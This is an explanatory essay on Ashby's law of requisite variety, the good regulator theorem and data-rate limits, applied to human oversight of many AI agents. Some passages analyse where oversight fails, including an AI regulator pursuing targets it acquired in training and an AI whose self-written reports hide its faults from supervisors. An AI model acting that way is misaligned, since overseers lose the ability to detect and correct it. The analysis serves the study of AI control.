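# The law of requisite variety and low-bandwidth human control of complex agent systems

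## What the law of requisite variety says

The law of requisite variety is a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It concerns regulators, such as thermostats, pilots and ministries, which respond to disturbances to keep some outcome acceptable. A regulator can hold the outcome steady only as far as the range of its responses matches the range of disturbances it faces. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), using only school algebra and a game with two players and a table of letters.

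The law has lately turned up in writing about artificial intelligence because it seems to bear on whether a person who sends a few instructions a day can control a company's thousands of AI agents. These agents are AI models that act through software tools over many steps and often direct one another. Ashby's theorem does not, as it stands, show that such control is impossible just because the person has a handful of responses and the agents have millions of possible behaviours. It does rule something out, and a short counting argument shows exactly what.

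### Counting variety

Variety is the number of distinguishable elements in a set. The sequence c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve elements but only three different ones, so its variety is three. Variety also depends on what the observer can distinguish. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms, each with eight possible positions. Someone standing close can distinguish 64 combinations, but someone too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Similarly, a manager who reads one-line summaries of what an agent did can distinguish far fewer states than an engineer with the full log.

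Variety is often easier to count in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of elements. Two possibilities have a variety of 1 bit, the 52 playing cards about 5.7 bits, and 1,024 possibilities 10 bits. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick (3 bits) but not their sex, and his wife can tell the sex (1 bit) but not the breed, together they can distinguish sixteen classes (4 bits).

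### Ashby's game

Two players, D and R, have this table in front of them.

| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D plays 1** | b | a | c |
| **D plays 2** | a | c | b |
| **D plays 3** | c | b | a |

D moves first and picks a row. R sees the row and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an a.

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. With different answers, R could instead force b every time, or c every time. To do any of this, R must see D's move before replying and have three different replies. Without the γ column, D wins by playing 3, because R can then choose only c or b.

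Ashby asked how badly R can do when D has more moves than R. Many tables let R do well however many moves each side has, so he restricted the question to tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In such a table, if R keeps to one reply, every change of move by D changes the outcome. The table he used, shown below, has nine moves for D and three for R.

| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
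|---|---|---|---|
| **D plays 1** | f | f | k |
| **D plays 2** | k | e | f |
| **D plays 3** | m | k | a |
| **D plays 4** | b | b | b |
| **D plays 5** | c | q | c |
| **D plays 6** | h | h | m |
| **D plays 7** | j | d | d |
| **D plays 8** | a | p | j |
| **D plays 9** | l | n | h |

Suppose R chooses one reply to each row in advance, aiming to produce as few different outcomes as possible. An outcome can appear only once in each column, so it appears at most three times in the whole table. One outcome can therefore cover at most three rows, and nine rows need at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. The same proof shows that with r rows and c columns, R's replies produce at least r/c different outcomes.

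In some tables, R cannot get the number of outcomes close to the minimum. In this one, R can get k from rows 1, 2 and 3, but row 4 contains only b, and row 5 contains only c and q, which appear in no other row. Across the whole table, the fewest outcomes R can achieve is five (k, b, c, h and j). Having enough moves is therefore necessary for good regulation but not sufficient.

Write V(D) for the variety of D's moves, V(R) for the variety of R's moves and V(E) for the variety of the outcomes, all in bits. Division becomes subtraction, and the law reads:

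V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

If D's variety is fixed and R is already making the best moves the table allows, only more variety in R's moves can further reduce the variety of outcomes. Ashby summarized this as "variety can destroy variety".

### Disturbances that need no answer

Living things and machines do not meet every disturbance with a counter-move. A tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of bites and knocks to nothing much, and the tortoise need not know which one arrived. Ashby set it against a fencer without armour, who survives by watching his opponent and parrying each thrust as it comes. The shell is a passive block. The restriction on repeated outcomes leaves such blocks out of the table, so Ashby put them back. If each outcome may appear up to k times in a column, one outcome can serve for k times as many rows, and the floor drops accordingly:

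V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where K = log₂ k

Popular versions of the law often omit K and require a regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances. F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn reject that version in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, using a bacterium as a counterexample. It has roughly two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in an environment with many kinds of threat.

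Suppose a delivery depot may face any of 1,024 distinguishable problems each morning, which is 10 bits of variety. Because of slack in the timetable, the problems fall into groups of eight that all lead to the same outcome for any given response, which removes 3 bits. The depot's owner accepts four outcomes, on time and three degrees of slightly late, so 2 bits may remain. The regulator must therefore supply at least 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 bits, or 32 different responses. The dispatcher need not produce all 32 herself, since software, a rule book or a deputy may supply some of them.

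Counting treats a rare disturbance and a common one alike. Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty, weights each by its probability, and Ashby showed that the law survives the change:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D) − K

H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about R's reply once D's move is known. It is zero when D's move determines the reply, and it grows as R's replies become more random. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) gives a version of the same inequality and calls this term the lack of requisite knowledge. Having many possible responses doesn't help a regulator that can't tell which one fits.

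In this form the law closely resembles Shannon's theorem that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information it can carry. Ashby returned to this connection in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958). For regulation, the connection means that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel (the most information it can carry in a given time). Control engineers later derived sharper versions of this limit for unstable machines. Ashby set his readers an exercise about a ship. The telegraph from bridge to engine room can order one of nine speeds every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together they carry at most about 6.3 bits per second. Experience shows that ships can be steered adequately this way, so the gusts, shoals and traffic that need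 an active response cannot normally exceed that rate.

### The parts of a regulated system

Ashby gave each part of the game a physical counterpart. His standard example is a water bath with a thermostat.

- D is the source of disturbance: cold water that someone pours in, draughts, a cold flask that someone lowers into the bath.
- T is the table, which here means the physics that R has to take as given: how much water there is, how fast it loses heat, how much a minute of heating warms it.
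- R is the regulator, the thermostat with its heater.
- E stands for the essential variables, the few quantities that somebody needs to keep within limits. For the bath there is one, the temperature.
- The acceptable set (Ashby wrote η) contains the values of E that will do, say 36 to 37°C.

A good regulator stops information about D from reaching E. Ashby imagined choosing between two baths by comparing a day's temperature record from each. The better bath is the one whose record shows no sign of what happened to it. Likewise, people in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds down cannot tell what the weather is like.

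Someone also has to choose the target of 36 to 37°C. Ashby called whoever does this C, for controller, but "goal-setter" is clearer, since in ordinary speech a controller may be the thermostat. If R is a perfect regulator, the goal-setter has complete control of the outcome, because R achieves whichever target they choose, whatever D does. The goal-setter doesn't need to know about the draughts. The inequality sets a minimum for R's variety, while the goal-setter needs only enough variety to tell R which target to aim at.

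Whether a person can control thousands of agents with a few instructions a day therefore depends on the person's role. If the person is R, and has to meet each disturbance with their own response, a few instructions will be far too few in all but the quietest settings. If the person sets the goals and something else is R, the law does not rule out control, provided that R has enough variety.

### The size of the system does not enter the formula

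*Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's papers, says that many later references to the law either distort it or have little connection with what he wrote. One very common distortion appears in the Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Law of Requisite Variety*, which says the regulator's variety must equal or exceed the variety "in the system being regulated". *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) generalises this into a law of requisite complexity, under which a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls.

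V(D) counts disturbances, the things that would push E outside the acceptable set if R did nothing. The number of states or parts in the system is not in the formula. A simple thermostat with two states, on and off, can regulate a bath whose water has astronomically many molecular states, because hardly any of the differences among those states would move the temperature out of range. Ashby made the same point about very large systems: size in itself is not the source of the difficulty.

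The mistake matters for AI agents because it makes human control look impossible by definition. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that the behavioural variety of agents grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy while human cognitive variety stays fixed, so that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They write the requirement as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. But the right-hand side is the information that O and A share, which can never exceed H(O). The inequality therefore holds for every overseer, even one who does nothing, so it cannot show that human oversight fails.

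They describe H(A) as the behaviour "requiring regulation". That qualification matters because an agent may have ten thousand ways to write a correct report, and none of them needs a counter-move. Elsewhere in the same paper, they multiply human variety by a gain from automated triage, summaries and escalation, and ask that the product match the variety of the agents. This sensibly concedes that the regulator can be more than the human, but it still compares the regulator with everything the agents might do, whereas the law compares it only with the part that would do harm.

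Large systems also tend to bring more disturbance, and Ashby gave two reasons. Any uncertainty about a part's starting state counts towards D, and so does anything that reaches a part from outside. A thousand agents that each read different web pages add a thousand possible sources of disturbance. How much they add to V(D) depends on whether the disturbances really differ from one another, which only someone who knows the particular system can find out.

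### Whether a real case fits the table

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a statement about how letters can be arranged in a rectangle, and he compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square but three cannot. It is therefore also a misreading to treat the law as an empirical generalisation, since no machine can refute or confirm it.

What people can reasonably dispute is whether a given situation has the form of the table. A few things need checking.

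*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes in a footnote that the law's result depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and calls this the key assumption in any real application. If one analyst sorts a month of agent errors into five kinds and another sorts the same errors into five thousand, they will reach very different conclusions about how much variety the regulator needs. The relevant count puts two disturbances in the same class when the same response deals with both.

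*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticizes Ashby's examples because each action of the environment requires its own specific reaction. The paper adds that the law as he stated it ignores scale, since a large disturbance calls for a large response and many small ones may not be a substitute. In principle, Ashby's table of outcomes for each pairing of disturbance and response can account for scale, because a response too weak to help leads to a bad outcome in that cell. The complaint about scale is still a fair warning about applying the law, because someone who counts responses without filling in the cells will miss the problem.

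The regulator also has to detect the disturbance in time and use the response it has. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system can do from what it will do, and applies the law to what it will do. A heating system strong enough for a blizzard is no use if someone has configured it never to run at full power, or if it measures the temperature once a year. An overseer's authority to stop an agent is likewise no use if the overseer doesn't read the alert until the next morning.

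In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a one-off audit is unsuitable as the only oversight for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths, because it happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. He is appropriately cautious in calling this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about how much the agents vary between audits.

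Ashby was less careful in his own boldest application of the law. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted by the law to the regulating power of one man and no more. He conceded that this would have to be tested in the future, and valued the claim mainly for being exact. The part that needs testing is whether Hitler was the only regulator. If he was, the limit follows. If he set goals and a large administration regulated on his behalf, the country could be under much more regulation than one man could supply, and how much of it served his goals would depend on how well the administration followed them.

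### When the regulator is too small

Suppose the depot dispatcher, counting everything that helps her, has only eight responses (3 bits) but needs 32 (5 bits). Ashby listed the possibilities for someone in her position.

The owner can lower her standards. With 3 bits of response, the variety of outcomes cannot fall below 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 bits, so she has to accept at least sixteen possible outcomes instead of four. Ashby thought this a somewhat trivial solution, though it is probably the usual one. Since the total amount of control is limited, a regulator has to choose what to control and what to leave unregulated. An ecologist, for example, may control outbreaks of an infection but not its gradual spread, or fight viruses but not bacilli.

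She can look for a constraint, a regularity that makes the real variety of the disturbances smaller than it looks. British traffic lights have three lamps, which could show eight combinations but only show four. An anti-aircraft predictor works because aeroplanes cannot jump from one point in the sky to another. If the depot's 1,024 problems turn out to be different forms of just 256, V(D) falls to 8 bits and her eight responses may be enough. Ashby spent most time on this possibility because finding a constraint is a regulator's "only hope" when its capacity and the standards are both fixed.

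The dispatcher can also enlarge the regulator to 32 or more responses. The management theorist Stafford Beer later described such strategies as attenuating the variety that reaches a manager and amplifying the manager's own. Under the law, amplification requires extra capacity from another source. A dispatcher who can distinguish and choose among only eight things cannot produce 32 well-chosen responses alone, and a person who sends a few instructions a day to a thousand agents faces the same kind of limit. A small act of selection may be enough to bring in the extra capacity.

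## How a small controller can obtain a larger regulator: Ashby's general, thermostat and mechanics

People who discuss AI risk online sometimes cite the law of requisite variety to argue that nobody will be able to control AI systems much more capable than humans. The argument runs as follows.

1. An advanced AI system can do far more distinguishable things than any person or team of people can.
2. Only variety can destroy variety.
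3. People can take in information and give orders only at a limited rate, which rises slowly if at all.
4. So people cannot keep an advanced AI system within limits they would accept.

The argument fails at step 1 as stated, because the law is about the number of different disturbances, and most of what a capable system can do doesn't disturb anything that anyone needs to protect. If "things" is changed to "harmful things that each need a different response", step 1 may well be true of a system with access to a company's code, money and customers.

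The repaired argument applies even when the machine isn't hostile. Suppose an AI system always reports truthfully, notices every problem, and refers a decision to a committee of people whenever it is unsure what they would want. It is unsure about one decision in 10,000, and the committee can settle 50 questions a day. The committee keeps up as long as the system makes no more than 500,000 decisions a day. At five million decisions a day, the committee receives 500 questions and leaves 450 unanswered.

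### The general's two channels

Ashby set his readers an exercise that illustrates the argument better than most of the examples its supporters use. A general faces an enemy army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or 10 million bits in all. His intelligence comes through ten signallers. Each sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours, in a code that carries 2 bits per letter, so the general receives

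10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day,

about a seventeenth of what the enemy can do. The next exercise supposes that his intelligence is complete and looks at his orders instead. He can dictate 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, which comes to 360,000 bits a day, less than 4 per cent of the variety he faces. Even a general who knew everything could not say enough to counter every manoeuvre. To manage alone, he would need about 27 of every 28 bits of enemy movement to be harmless or predictable.

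Real generals command armies against such odds because they don't answer each manoeuvre themselves. When an enemy patrol appears behind a farmhouse, a lieutenant deals with it and the general may never hear of it. Many of the general's orders set objectives, and choosing one of 1,024 campaign plans takes only 10 bits. The exercise leaves out the lieutenants, much as Ashby's remark about Hitler leaves out the administration. Ashby supplied the missing part, in general terms, in the next section of his book.

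### What the goal-setter has to send

In that section, Ashby has the regulator R receive both orders from the goal-setter C and information about the disturbances D. If R follows the orders and regulates perfectly, C can even obtain a chosen sequence of outcomes, such as a, b, a, c, c, a in the three-by-three game.

In three exercises, Ashby gives rates for the links between the parts. C wants to determine the outcome E at 20 bits per second. D produces disturbances at 5 bits per second, but the surroundings (T, the table of the game) absorb most of this, so E would vary at only 2 bits per second if R did nothing.

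- The link from D to R must carry at least 2 bits per second. R only has to distinguish disturbances that would make a difference to the outcome.
- The link from C to R must carry at least 20 bits per second, since C cannot choose among 2²⁰ outcomes with fewer.
- The link from R to T must carry at least 20 bits per second as well. Adding R's two tasks together gives 22, which is enough if D's effects fall into four classes each second and R has a separate move for every pairing of target and class. Sometimes one move can serve for several pairings. In the three-by-three game, three moves are enough to hit any of three targets against any of three disturbances.

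The capacity C needs in its link to R does not depend on D. If D produced 5,000 bits per second and 2,000 of them reached E, R would need a link to the disturbances of at least 2,000 bits per second, but C would still need 20 bits per second to R. That rate is high because this C wants to change the outcome continually, as a pianist does. Someone who picks one of eight room temperatures each morning needs 3 bits a day.

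The impossibility argument goes wrong between steps 3 and 4, where it compares human capacity with the variety of disturbances that R has to match. The law rules out human control only if people have to be R themselves or cannot get an R that is good enough and pursues the target they send.

### Design as selection

To obtain the regulator R, the goal-setter has to supply information. Ashby measured how much by treating design as communication from the maker to the machine. Designing a machine means selecting it from all the machines that could have resulted. Ashby suggested imagining that the designer has to do everything by telephone. The amount of design is then the amount of information in the call.

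By this measure, a shopper choosing one of three radios, an engineer choosing one of three circuits, and an owner setting a three-way switch on a finished radio all do the same amount of design, log₂ 3 or about 1.6 bits. The owner needs to know only how the switch changes the sound, not what is inside the radio. People who write instructions for an AI model without understanding its inner workings design in the same way.

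A small selection can provide a great deal of regulation. In one of Ashby's examples, the mains voltage to a man's electrical apparatus fluctuates hundreds of times a second, too fast for him to correct by hand. A manufacturer's catalogue lists a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. He orders the stabiliser, and it keeps the voltage steady all year. Choosing one of three items is again a selection of 1.6 bits.

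Ashby admitted that the manufacturer had done nearly all the work here, and compared the man to a crane driver. The energy that lifts the load comes from coal or some other fuel, not from the driver's push on the lever. An engineer who designs cranes will deny that the driver's strength has been amplified, while a dock manager with a locomotive to load will care only that it gets onto the ship. Ashby thought both were right. His law says regulation cannot be magnified directly, just as the conservation of energy says power cannot, but both laws allow someone to draw on another source.

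### The thermostat and the mechanics

A water bath needs correcting 100 times a day, and each correction is a choice between warming and cooling, or 1 bit. Over a year that comes to 36,500 bits. The owner could probably supply them himself if he were willing to stay beside the bath. If he can instead design a thermostat with 1,000 bits of selection, it will supply the 36,500 bits for him, which Ashby counted as an amplification of about 36 times. If the thermostat lasts ten years, the amplification is about 365 times, because the owner designs it only once.

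The extra capacity comes partly from whoever made the components and partly from the bath itself. The thermostat responds directly to the water's temperature, so that information never passes through the owner. His limited capacity restricts only what has to go through him.

In Ashby's last example, twenty men have to keep the temperature and humidity steady in two thousand rooms. If they work the controls by hand, each man has a hundred rooms and they may well fail. They may succeed if they can regulate at two levels, getting machines to condition the air and spending their own time maintaining the machines.

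Ashby gave no figures for this case, but invented ones can illustrate the size of the effect. If each room needs a 1-bit correction every ten minutes, the whole building needs 288,000 bits a day. If each air-conditioner also breaks down once a year, in one of sixteen ways, the mechanics face between five and six breakdowns a day. Identifying the room takes about 11 bits and identifying the fault takes 4, so the twenty mechanics together must supply about 82 bits a day.

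Ashby pointed out that amplification is not guaranteed. If every air-conditioner broke down once an hour, the mechanics would need about 720,000 bits a day and would do better to remove the machines and work the controls by hand.

### What amplification requires

The thermostat works because its disturbances repeat. Ashby considered a bath disturbed each minute by a draught, a patch of sunshine or a cold object. Four hundred such minutes can play out in 3⁴⁰⁰ different ways, a variety of about 634 bits. But the same three disturbances recur, so a machine with the right response to each can handle the whole sequence. There are only 27 ways to assign three responses to three disturbances, so picking the right assignment takes less than 5 bits.

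If a fourth kind of disturbance occurs, the machine may have no suitable response. Ashby thought that disturbances which never recur were uncommon. His possible example was an observatory preparing for a supernova, which its director is unlikely to see twice. Such disturbances make up a larger share of those that AI agents face. Failed network connections and badly formatted dates recur every day, but a person trying to trick the agents has good reason to do something new.

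Repetition also requires deciding what counts as success over the whole series. One win is enough for someone with three lottery tickets, but someone tried for murder three times needs an acquittal every time. A thermostat that makes the right correction 99.9 per cent of the time will make about 36 mistakes in a year. That hardly matters for a water bath, but the thermostat would be useless if any single mistake were fatal.

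A large regulator is also hard to design, because the right design has to be found among an astronomical number of wrong ones. Ashby compares this to searching for one particular atom in the visible universe, a choice of about 1 in 10⁷³. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across his page. A searcher who could ask which half of the universe holds the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, would find it in just over four minutes at one question a second.

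To use this method on a machine, the designer must be able to get part of the design right before the rest. A machine with 50 dials, each with 25 positions, has about 10⁷⁰ possible settings. If each dial controls a separate part that the designer can test on its own, 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials are enough. If every dial affects every part, the designer cannot test the parts separately. Ashby therefore thought that whether people can build a large regulator in a reasonable time depends a good deal on whether it divides into parts.

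Large AI models do not divide neatly in this way. A training procedure uses an enormous number of examples to adjust billions of numerical settings together. Developers avoid having to search one setting at a time, but they also do not learn what each part does, which testing the parts separately would have shown them. Most of the selection comes from the examples and the training procedure.

An outside source like this is always necessary. People can select a machine in stages, but the total selection cannot exceed the sum of the stages. Identifying one card in a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so someone who has received a 2-bit clue and a 3-bit clue needs another 0.7 bits. Ashby gives the example of a husband who decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest of the choice to his wife. If she narrows the choice to two models and can't decide, she may toss a coin.

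### Whether the regulator pursues the target

The husband gets a car that costs less than £1,000, but his wife, or the coin, chooses everything else about it. Similarly, the goal-setter's few instructions leave most of R's behaviour open, and other influences determine the rest. If those influences are consistently biased towards something the goal-setter does not want, R's behaviour will be too. This is the most serious objection to relying on amplification when the outside source is an AI model or the company that trained it.

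Chance is safer in this respect because it is not biased toward any outcome. Ashby called a source random if it is uncorrelated with the system under study. Yesterday's price of a gold share would be random for an experiment on a rat in a maze, but not for one on the financial system. The text and feedback that shape an AI model are not random in this sense because they reflect many human purposes, including those of people other than the goal-setter.

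Ashby avoided this problem by stipulating that R must obey C. The stipulation matters because a player in his game who can force outcome a can just as easily force b or c. A regulator that can achieve any target its owner sets can also achieve one that a thief sets, or one that it acquired by accident in training.

Making a machine with desired properties, such as an R that obeys, is itself an act of regulation, because the maker has to prevent all the undesired versions. Ashby accepted that a regulator must therefore come either from natural selection or from another regulator. He denied that this leads to an infinite regress, because evolution has had a very long time to produce the first regulators.

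That answer explains why good regulators exist, but it does not help someone who needs a regulator with a particular goal. Ashby's favourite case of amplification is the brain. Genes build a brain that learns from its surroundings and ends up with far more capacity than they could have specified directly. This is good evidence that a small source can produce a much larger regulator, but it is poor evidence that the regulator will keep serving the source's purposes. A celibate monk's brain, for example, regulates his life capably but does nothing to pass on his genes.

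R must also be very reliable. Suppose, in the exercise about C and D, that R's link to the disturbances carried only 1 bit per second instead of the 2 it needs. At least 1 bit per second of disturbance would reach the outcome. If the outcome could carry only 20 bits per second, at most 19 of them could reflect C's choices.

For the committee that answers an AI system's questions, the corresponding figure is the share of decisions the system cannot make alone. If the number of decisions grows tenfold, that share has to fall to a tenth of its current value for the committee's workload to stay the same. We cannot tell from the law whether AI systems will improve fast enough for this. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one kind of work to another.

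The goal-setter may also find it hard to tell when R is failing. Ashby showed that a regulator cannot be perfect if it receives information about disturbances only through their effect on the outcome, because the better it holds the outcome steady, the less information it receives. A thermostat cannot respond to a cold flask until the flask has begun to cool the water. Similarly, people who judge R only by its results learn little about how R is producing those results as long as they are acceptable, and the first sign of a fault is a bad result.

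This does no harm with a water bath, because the temperature drifts by half a degree before it drifts by ten. It is much worse when the first bad result may be a disaster. Ashby contrasts the thermostat with a mouse that runs for its hole when it sees the cat, before the claws reach it. To act before the harm, as the mouse does, the goal-setter needs to see some of what R is doing as well as what it achieves.

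### How long the goal message has to be

People's limited capacity restricts how precisely they can tell R what they want. If human values are intricate, the message describing them might be extremely long.

Ashby has an exercise about how much information it takes to choose a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities, specifying it takes about 50,000 bits. If the Queen selects it from three submitted designs, it takes 1.6 bits. The number of bits depends on the alternatives, not on the stamp. In the same way, there is no single number of bits in human values. The length of the message depends on which other goals R might have pursued without it.

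At one extreme, R has no information about what people want, and their wants follow no pattern. The message must then state whether each possible outcome is acceptable, which takes one bit per outcome. If thirty yes-or-no features describe an outcome, there are 2³⁰ outcomes, and the message is more than a billion bits long. At 360,000 bits a day, the general would need about eight years to dictate it. With forty features, he would need more than 8,000 years.

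At the other extreme, the features are independent. Each must be present, must be absent, or doesn't matter, so specifying thirty features takes 30 × log₂ 3, or about 48 bits. The general could dictate that in six seconds. Ashby allowed for targets made of several requirements, such as a bath that should usually stay between 36 and 37°C and recover within a minute if something pushes it ten degrees off.

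Human preferences lie somewhere between the two. People cannot list the requirements one by one, because whether it is acceptable to withhold a piece of information, for example, depends on who is asking, why, and what they already know. But preferences are not an arbitrary list of outcomes either, since people can predict what their friends would object to. How close preferences come to the easy end is an open question.

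A shared background can shorten the message. An instruction such as "run the depot as its owner would want" is only a few words long, but a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing may already distinguish many of the relevant possibilities. The instruction then resembles the Queen's choice among three stamp designs, and is limited in the same way. The artists have done almost all the selecting, and if all three designs are bad, she cannot choose a good one.

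People can also send the message gradually, as corrections. Ashby describes the children's game in which a blindfolded player looks for a hidden object while the others tell him whether he is getting hotter or colder. Each call carries very little information, but together the calls reliably lead him to the object. Corrections are a promising way to convey complicated goals, because people can often recognise what they want even when they could not have described it beforehand.

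It does require that wrong steps be safe and that the calls give some direction. If the players can say only "no, try again" while he picks among 1,024 hiding places at random, without remembering which he has tried, he will need 1,024 attempts on average. If they can tell him which half of the remaining places to search, he will need ten calls.

The longer a fixed message remains in use against new disturbances, the less information people have to supply per day. If their goals are stable, they may therefore be able to supply even a long message. If their goals keep changing, they must keep sending R information. In the worst case, R would need a message almost as long as a complete description of a person, and would have to keep consulting people about every major decision. The committee's problem would then return, because people couldn't answer fast enough.

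### Who needs a model of the system

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved the good regulator theorem. In their summary, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two correspond state for state. Modeling the system is therefore necessary, though engineers had regarded it as one method among many. If people had to correspond state for state with an advanced AI system to control it, the theorem would revive the impossibility argument.

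The proof shows only that the simplest of the best regulators gives one response to each state of the system. Let S be the system's state, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome they produce together. A good regulator keeps the entropy of Z as low as possible. Suppose that in some state the regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome x and sometimes to outcome y, where x is at least as common overall as y. If the regulator always produced x in that state, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and their entropy would fall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but the simplest regulator uses only one of them. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and this function is the only model the theorem requires.

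The regulator may give the same reply to several states, so the correspondence is a homomorphism, a mapping that can merge states, and need not be an isomorphism. A thermostat, for example, switches on in every cold state of the bath and off in every warm state, which makes it a very crude model of the water. If one reply is best in all states, the ideal regulator always gives that reply, and it still counts as a model under the proof's definition. The theorem does not show how to build a good regulator.

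It also does not require the goal-setter to have a model of the disturbances. The model belongs in whatever chooses the replies, which for the water bath is the thermostat.

The people who keep R in working order are in a different position because they regulate R. Their actions must depend on R's condition, at least closely enough to distinguish faults that need different repairs. The twenty mechanics need a model of the air-conditioners and their sixteen faults, but not of the weather. People who supervise an AI regulator likewise need to know how it can go wrong.

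The impossibility argument is most likely to be right when the disturbances are R's own faults. An AI regulator may have far more than sixteen faults, and they may be harder to detect than an air-conditioner's. When an air-conditioner fails, anyone in the room can feel the heat. But if an AI regulator also writes the reports people use to judge its work, some faults may leave every report looking normal, and the supervisors will not know that anything needs repair.

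## How few bits can steady an unstable machine

Ashby's law seldom gives a number for a real machine, because someone must first count the disturbances. Control engineers have found an exact number for machines that drift away from their target unless corrected, when the corrections depend on reports sent over a link of limited capacity. The number is the minimum capacity the link needs, and it can be very small even for a large machine.

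### One bit for each doubling

A cart sits near the crest of a hill. If nobody pushes it, its distance from the crest doubles every second. A sensor beside the track measures the cart's position exactly, but a distant controller knows only that the cart is somewhere in a 2-metre window centred on the crest.

The sensor sends one bit, which shows whether the cart is in the left or right half of the window, and the window shrinks to 1 metre. Over the next second it doubles back to 2 metres. The controller can calculate where the middle of the window is, so it pushes the cart far enough to bring the middle back to the crest. At one bit a second, this cycle can repeat forever. At two bits a second, the window halves every second, and after ten seconds the cart is within a millimetre of the crest. At one bit every two seconds, the window doubles every two seconds, and eventually the controller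 can't keep the cart near the crest.

A cleverer controller cannot make up for the missing bits, because pushing the cart only moves the window, and narrowing it requires a report.

### The data-rate theorem

Most machines have several parts or motions that drift at different speeds. Engineers can often describe a linear system, in which doubling every deviation doubles its effects, as a set of separate modes. At each step, a mode's deviation multiplies by a growth factor λ. If the size of λ is above 1, the deviation grows when left alone, and if it is below 1, the deviation dies away. The data-rate theorem says that a controller can stabilise the system only if the link carries

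R > Σ log₂|λ| bits per step,

where the sum covers only the growth factors of size 1 or more.

According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Tatikonda and Mitter generalised the theorem for systems without noise, while Nair and Evans, and Sahai and Mitter, proved counterparts for noisy ones. Nair, Fagnani, Zampieri and Evans reviewed the field in *Feedback control under data rate constraints* (2007).

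In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues extended the result to nonlinear machines close to their target. Their proof generalises the argument about the cart. At each step, the region where the machine might be grows in volume by a factor equal to the product of the unstable growth factors. A message of R bits divides that region into 2^R cells, so the controller keeps up only if 2^R is larger than that product.

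Suppose a machine has growth factors 4, 1.5 and 0.9. The first two multiply the volume by 6 at each step, so the link must carry more than log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits per step. The third mode shrinks, so it requires no bits, but it doesn't lower the total either, because shrinkage in one direction doesn't offset growth in another.

A link can average a fractional number of bits per step by sending longer messages less often. In the scheme Nair and colleagues used for their proof, the sensor reports once and then stays silent for a fixed number of steps. Over ten steps, the example's uncertainty grows by a factor of 6¹⁰, about 60 million, and a single 26-bit message can distinguish 67 million cells. They did not propose this as a practical control law. In practice, the effect of a small gust just after a report could grow about 260,000 times before the next one.

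Adding a thousand parts with growth factors of 0.99 makes the machine much richer but leaves the minimum rate at 2.58 bits per step, because the bandwidth a controller needs depends on the machine's instability, not its richness. If the thousand parts have growth factors of 1.01 instead, they add 1,000 × log₂ 1.01, or about 14.4 bits per step. A cheap device on each part that lowers its factor from 1.01 to 0.99 would remove the need to send these extra bits over the long link, although each device would need local information about its part.

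A stable part can still stray too far from its target. One with a growth factor of 0.99 that is pushed by up to 1 millimetre at every step can end up 100 millimetres away. If that error is unacceptable, something still has to correct it.

### Noise, delay and changing growth

The minimum rate keeps errors from growing without limit, but it may leave them enormous. Lecture notes from Caltech give the size of the remaining error when disturbances keep arriving. With one variable, a minimum rate of H and disturbances that range over a width w, the worst error in the long run is at least

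(w/2) / (1 − 2^−(R−H)).

If gusts move the cart by up to half a metre either way each second, this comes to 1 metre at two bits a second, 7.5 metres at 1.1 bits and 72 metres at 1.01 bits.

Delay makes this worse. The version by Nair and colleagues includes a one-step delay, which doesn't change the minimum rate because the controller can calculate the effects of its own earlier pushes. But it can't correct for a gust until a report of it arrives. If reports arrive ten seconds late, a gust that pushes the cart half a metre will have moved it 512 metres before the controller can react, so no data rate is high enough to keep the cart within 100 metres.

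A language model in the control loop adds a delay of this kind. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) points out that a model takes time to produce its output, so the output is based on data from before the model started. In the surveyed work on driving and other physical systems, the model usually plans or supervises while a lower-level controller makes the fast corrections.

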